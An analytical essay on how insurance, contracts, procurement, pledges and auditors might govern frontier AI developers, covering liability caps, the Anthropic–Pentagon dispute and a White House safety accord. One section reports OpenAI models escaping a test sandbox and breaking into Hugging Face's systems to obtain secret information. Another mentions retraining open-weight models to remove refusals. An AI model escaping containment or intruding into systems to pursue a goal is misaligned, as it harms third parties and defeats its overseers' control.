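Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $100bn of harm, and a safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $500m of expected harm a year. An insurer with a $2bn limit would save only $10m a year in expected claims, so it would have little reason to insist on the safeguard if it cost $50m. Even with a $20bn limit, which Trout considers the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, the insurer would save $100m a year.

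Insurance cannot deter human extinction through claims, since nobody would be left to make or pay them. Trout accepts this, but expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to also reduce the chance of the largest. This is plausible for some precautions, such as protecting a model from theft, which could prevent both a costly cyberattack and something much worse. The argument is less convincing for dangers that appear only in more capable systems, because smaller accidents might not reveal them.

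Trout has also proposed that the government charge developers a premium for the risks no insurer will take. The charge would work like a tax. Because developers would pay it before anything happened, it could deter them from risking even a disaster that no one could compensate for. But officials would have to estimate the risk themselves, and developers would pay only because the law required it.

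### Would Chinese developers join?

An American insurance mandate could apply to Chinese companies that sell AI services in the United States. It would have little influence over a developer that sells elsewhere, or one that publishes an open-weight model for Americans to download. A mutual dominated by American companies would have even less influence, since a Chinese developer would have to open its models to foreign competitors to join, and China's government is already expanding AI insurance at home. Investors in catastrophe bonds might be willing to cover a Chinese company, but sanctions or a dispute over the facts could stop them from paying.

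Tran considers nuclear liability a possible model for AI harms that cross borders, but doubts that states competing over AI would agree to pool compensation. States have pooled very little even for nuclear power. By the NRC's figures, a convention that the United States has joined would add at most about $57m after an American accident, while the domestic scheme would provide more than $16bn.

WANO is a more hopeful precedent, since Chinese and American reactor operators both accept its reviews. But those operators do not compete for the same customers, and much of what they show one another has little commercial value. An AI developer that let a foreign rival examine its safeguards might reveal how to copy or attack its model.

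## AI contracts, company pledges and outside auditors

Frontier developers can manage without much insurance, but they need customers, who must agree to their contracts. A business in Lisbon that uses an American AI model accepts much the same standard terms as one in Nairobi. Those terms could spread safety practices across borders, as the card networks' contracts spread the PCI DSS security standard. But most of the terms cover who pays when something goes wrong, and those that require precautions usually apply to the customer.

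### From the developer to the job applicant

Suppose a Dutch software company makes a tool that ranks job applications and sells it to a German supermarket chain. The tool runs on an OpenAI model that the Dutch company rents through Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI is the developer, Microsoft the cloud provider, the Dutch company the deployer and the supermarket the end customer. The applicants have no say in any of these contracts.

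OpenAI's usage policies forbid uses such as developing weapons or breaking into other people's computers. Microsoft's code of conduct for its business AI services also asks customers to test their applications thoroughly, limit harmful inputs and outputs, and provide human oversight where appropriate. The Dutch company has good reason to write similar rules into its contract with the supermarket, because it could lose its own account if the supermarket misuses the service. This is called a flow-down clause, and it is backed by a quick sanction, since Microsoft can suspend an account without suing.

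A cloud provider can detect some misuse from the traffic through its servers, but it will find it much harder to tell whether the Dutch company tested its tool for bias against older applicants.

The seller imposes these duties on the customer. In the opening section's example, by contrast, a hospital group made demands as a customer, and these reached the company that had trained the model. Under OpenAI's standard terms, the customer promises to use the model properly, while OpenAI disclaims most warranties about how the model will behave. Large customers may negotiate better terms, but most of their contracts are confidential.

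### Twelve months' fees

OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, with some exceptions. Suppose the cloud provider and the Dutch company use the same formula. The Dutch company pays €200,000 a year for the model and has ten customers like the supermarket, each paying it €100,000 a year. A fault in the model then makes the tool reject qualified women, and each customer faces €5m in compensation and legal costs.

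| Party | Pays out | Recovers from its supplier | Bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten end customers | €50m | €1m | €49m |
| Dutch software company | €1m | €0.2m | €0.8m |
| Cloud provider and developer together | €0.2m | – | €0.2m |

The two companies best placed to fix the model bear 0.4% of the loss. OpenAI also has many other customers and a reputation to protect, so its incentive to fix the model is stronger than that share suggests. But the liability cap depends on what the customer paid, not on how much harm the model does, so it weakens the incentive much as a low insurance policy limit does. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce a cap against deliberate wrongdoing, and no cap binds the rejected applicants, who can sue whichever company the law makes liable.

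Business customers have won better protection against copyright claims. In 2023 Microsoft, and then OpenAI, promised to defend paying customers sued for copyright infringement over a model's output. Microsoft requires customers that build their own applications on its cloud to keep certain filters on, instruct the model not to infringe copyright, test the application and keep the results. A customer that ignores these conditions risks losing Microsoft's protection.

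Here the seller takes on a loss that worried its customers, and the customers adopt precautions the seller specified, which is how advocates of insurance hope a policy will work. The customers wanted the seller to promise to cover that loss because they were the ones likely to be sued. They have less reason to pay for a similar promise about harm to strangers, the gap that Weil and Arnold identified.

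### Clauses that European law put there

No statute required those copyright promises, and OpenAI was restricting how customers could use its models before the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. Audit rights more often come from legislation. AI companies generally prefer to show a business customer an outside accountant's report on their security controls rather than let the customer inspect them. But the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a company that handles personal data for a customer to allow audits. Since January 2025, another EU law has required banks' contracts for important technology services to include rights of access and inspection. A German bank can therefore demand inspection rights that a supermarket using the same model may not get.

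The AI Act now also requires developers of general-purpose models to tell companies building on their models what those models can and cannot do. Its rules for high-risk systems, which include tools for screening job applicants, will require a written agreement between the maker of such a system and its suppliers, specifying the information and technical access the maker needs. The EU has postponed those rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

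The Dutch company's next contract may then look like private ordering even though the law dictated part of it. OpenAI might offer the same clause to customers in Canada to avoid maintaining two sets of terms. That would harmonise the contracts, but it would be poor evidence that market forces alone can do so.

### What large buyers ask for

Moreira Tomei and colleagues hope that procurement could harmonise AI practice across countries. This depends on buyers with suppliers in many countries. A company that buys from thirty countries saves money by using one list of requirements. If several such companies accept the same certificate, a supplier can earn it once and show it to all of them, as a shipowner does with a class certificate.

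Microsoft's security and privacy rules for suppliers have covered AI since 2024. Under these rules, some suppliers need certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, depending on how sensitive their use of AI is. An Indian call centre and a Polish recruitment firm could therefore need the same certificate to keep Microsoft as a customer, even if no law in either country requires it.

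An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may not make suppliers' systems equally safe. Unlike AIUC-1, the standard sets no minimum test score, so two certified suppliers can tolerate very different error rates. The supplier also usually chooses and pays the certifier. Microsoft's power over a call centre may not extend to a frontier developer, because Microsoft's own products depend on frontier models.

### A breach outside any contract

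In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had lowered their guardrails for the purpose. Metz reports in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that the models escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, by exploiting a flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for secret information that would help them in the test. Hugging Face reported an intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

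Metz mentions no contract that gave Hugging Face a say in how OpenAI ran its tests, and one is unlikely to have existed. OpenAI has published models on Hugging Face's site, so it had probably accepted the site's terms of use. Such terms might let Hugging Face close an account or claim damages after a breach, but they would not let it check the sandbox beforehand.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, chose to cooperate and thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, according to Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026). But a company can't bargain in advance with every developer whose models might attack it. Companies without a contract with the developer, like Hugging Face, have to rely on liability and computer crime law, or on someone who does have a contract and cares enough to insist on a better sandbox. OpenAI's customers had little reason to insist,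 because the test did not affect the service they were buying.

### Models that no supplier can switch off

Flow-down clauses work best when the seller can cut the buyer off. If the Dutch company starts using its account to write malicious software, Microsoft can close the account. But if the company has downloaded an open-weight model onto its own computers, the developer can't see what it is doing or cut off its access.

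Developers attach licences to open-weight models. Meta's licence for its Llama models lists forbidden uses, so Meta could sue a user who broke the licence if it found out and could identify the user. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. Users can also retrain an open-weight model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the licence can't physically prevent this.

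Contracts can still bind some users of open-weight models through cloud providers. The largest of these models need expensive servers, which many businesses rent from a cloud provider that can set its own rules on use. Those rules do not reach a criminal group with its own servers, or anyone who can make do with a smaller model on their own hardware. The provider's contract also binds only its customer, so it gives the model's developer no reason to test the next model more carefully.

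### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to keep two safety limits in its contract with the Pentagon. The contract was worth $200m, and Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic make its Claude models available for "all lawful uses". By Anthropic's account, reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

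In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, although the Pentagon could have bought another company's model instead. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. The order worked like a flow-down clause, except that it excluded a supplier for keeping safety restrictions. Contractors could still use Claude for other customers, according to MeriTalk's April article *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

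Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results.

| | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Who must pose the risk under the law | "An adversary" engaged in sabotage or subversion | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Did Anthropic's restrictions qualify? | No, it was enforcing contract terms in good faith | Yes, whatever its motive |
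| Was the designation retaliation for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The different wording of the two laws explains part of the conflict, but the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. According to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), Judge Rita Lin in California called the government's actions "illegal and baseless" and delayed the ruling for seven days so that the government could appeal.

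The Washington ruling matters more for anyone who hopes to build safety terms into AI products. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, so the contract's restrictions were built into the model. Judge Gregory Katsas held that this gave the Pentagon reason to worry that a defence system might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Built-in restrictions are the most reliable kind of safety clause, and the court treated that reliability as part of the danger. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

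Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The government urged the court on November 18 to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The ruling concerns government procurement, and a private customer that dislikes a supplier's restrictions has no comparable power. But the ruling shows that procurement can remove safety terms from contracts as well as add them.

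### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed a 308-word agreement on AI safety at the White House. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business, xAI. The agreement has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review points out that the agreement sets no penalties and puts no government agency in charge of compliance.

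The accord recommends four layers of controls but gives no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force in early December.

| Layer | Date agreed in December | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models during training and use | Plan by December 31, minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
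| An internal team that checks the controls | December 31 | The team's size and powers |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hired by December 31 | Qualifications, methods and when the audit must finish |
| An independent committee of the board | First review by January 31, if possible | What it must do about a serious problem |

The first layer covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. For the last layer, the companies promised only to "aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

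A committee can also be ineffective. In *A 'Morally Binding' White House Accord on AI Safety*, the AI commentator thezvi notes that OpenAI already had one when its models breached Hugging Face, and that the committee's members either did not get the information they needed or failed to act.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* found that the four commitments go little further than what frontier developers had already promised. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, told the Associated Press that the accord lacks the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports that were in the pledges companies made under President Biden. The Los Angeles Times carried the story as *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*.

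The accord gained wider support than SAFA, a private group that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier planned to set AI standards. Meta, xAI and Nvidia opposed SAFA, but all six companies signed the accord, perhaps because it requires less of them. Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out frontier models through their clouds, attended the meeting but do not appear to have signed.

The six companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Classification societies and card networks became influential by agreeing on minimum rules, but competitors that do so can violate competition law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that companies would need a narrow government waiver to agree on the pace of development. Thezvi thinks the promise to meet is close to a waiver in practice, since the White House is unlikely to prosecute companies for discussions it asked for. Private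 plaintiffs could still sue, and one lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products.

### Who chooses the auditors

Each company will choose its own auditor, and the accord does not provide for anyone else to pay. It sets no test of an auditor's independence and does not require companies to publish the audit results. A customer comparing two models may therefore learn only that both developers have hired an auditor.

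Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary at the US Treasury, warned that evaluators in this position are vulnerable to undue pressure. The Gujarat experiment supports that concern. The six signatories could copy its reform by paying into a common fund and letting someone outside the companies assign auditors at random. The accord does not prevent this, but few organisations are competent to test frontier models, so there would be few to choose from.

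OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access", which is more than auditors usually get. Such access would avoid one of the failures at the Ali Enterprises factory, where managers kept auditors out of parts of the building.

Auditors also need employees who feel free to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, told the Associated Press that the company had objected to the manner of communication with the evaluator METR. The researchers dispute the company's account, and OpenAI denies that the firings were about safety concerns. Whoever is right, the firings may make other employees less open with auditors.

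Competitors could check one another instead. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's models, according to a report in The Information summarised in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*. A rival has the necessary skill and doesn't depend on the developer for fees, but it may exaggerate faults or learn trade secrets. Nuclear operators already accept reviews from one another, though they mostly don't compete.

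### Directors' insurance

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, once dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", according to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026). But Sacks has suggested that directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when somebody sues a company's leaders for wrongful acts in running it, could give the accord some force.

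Suppose an insurer asks a developer whether it has put the four layers in place, and the developer answers yes. A model later causes a disaster, the share price falls and shareholders sue the directors. If the outside auditor never saw the model, the insurer may refuse to pay, and the directors could face the claims without cover. That risk would give directors a personal reason to make sure the answer is true.

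Underwriters now want to see model evaluations, records of bias tests and rules for human oversight, according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), an interview with David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders. The interview also describes how an insurer can treat a company's answers to underwriters as warranties and use them to deny a claim. Some insurers also run simulations to estimate how often an AI system will make errors, which Hindustan Times describes as a de facto audit of the technology.

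Directors' insurance would do little for a stranger harmed by an AI model, because it mostly covers claims about how leaders ran the company. A wealthy developer could also promise to cover its directors' costs itself instead of buying insurance. Checking the answers only after a disaster would repeat a problem from the payment card industry, where investigators found lapses at breached firms that assessors had recently approved. To prevent harm, the insurer would have to read the audit before selling the policy, and competition might discourage insurers from asking for it.

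### Auditors that a statute requires

Legislators can supply what the pledge lacks. Connecticut has a law on licensed verifiers, and California has one on AI auditors. Illinois has passed a bill, SB 315, that provides for audits of frontier developers. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* compares SB 315 with the Great American AI Act, a federal proposal that its two sponsors in the House of Representatives released as a discussion draft.

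| | White House accord | Illinois's SB 315 | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the audit | Voluntary | Legal duty | Legal duty |
| Who licenses the auditors | Nobody | – | A unit of the Commerce Department |
| What the auditor assesses | Whether the company's controls work as intended | Whether the company follows its own safety framework | That, and whether its precautions are adequate |

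The last row matters most because a developer whose safety framework requires only weak tests can pass an audit under SB 315 by carrying them out. The federal draft would also require the auditor to judge whether those tests were good enough to deal with catastrophic risks, and to recommend changes if they weren't. The draft did not require companies to follow the recommendations, though an aide to one of the sponsors told Transformer that the final bill would.

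Licensing does not remove every conflict of interest. Under the federal draft, the developer would still hire the auditor, so auditors might compete by being lenient, as classification societies and rating agencies have done. The government could withdraw a lenient auditor's licence, but it would first have to detect the leniency.

The draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, which could affect state audit requirements. House Democrats signalled strong opposition, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too.

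### Developers outside the United States

All six signatories of the accord are American, but some foreign developers have made similar promises elsewhere. In 2024, 16 companies from several continents, including China's Zhipu AI, signed a voluntary commitment to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes a British minister saying that the companies had agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. That promise is stronger than anything in the accord, but it also relies on each company to judge itself.

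The most binding duties on foreign developers come from their own governments. France's Mistral must follow the EU's AI Act. China has required security assessments of many public generative AI services since 2023, though its priorities include controlling political content. A Chinese developer that sells access to its models also sets terms of use, but these bind its customers. If an American cloud provider hosts the developer's open-weight model, the developer may not be a party to the customer's contract.

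Governments have no agreement that would harmonise these duties. In September 2026 the G20 countries, which include China, endorsed American-backed principles that discourage new AI regulation. The same month, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents, but they announced no common safety requirements and no arrangement for auditors from one country to examine models in the other.
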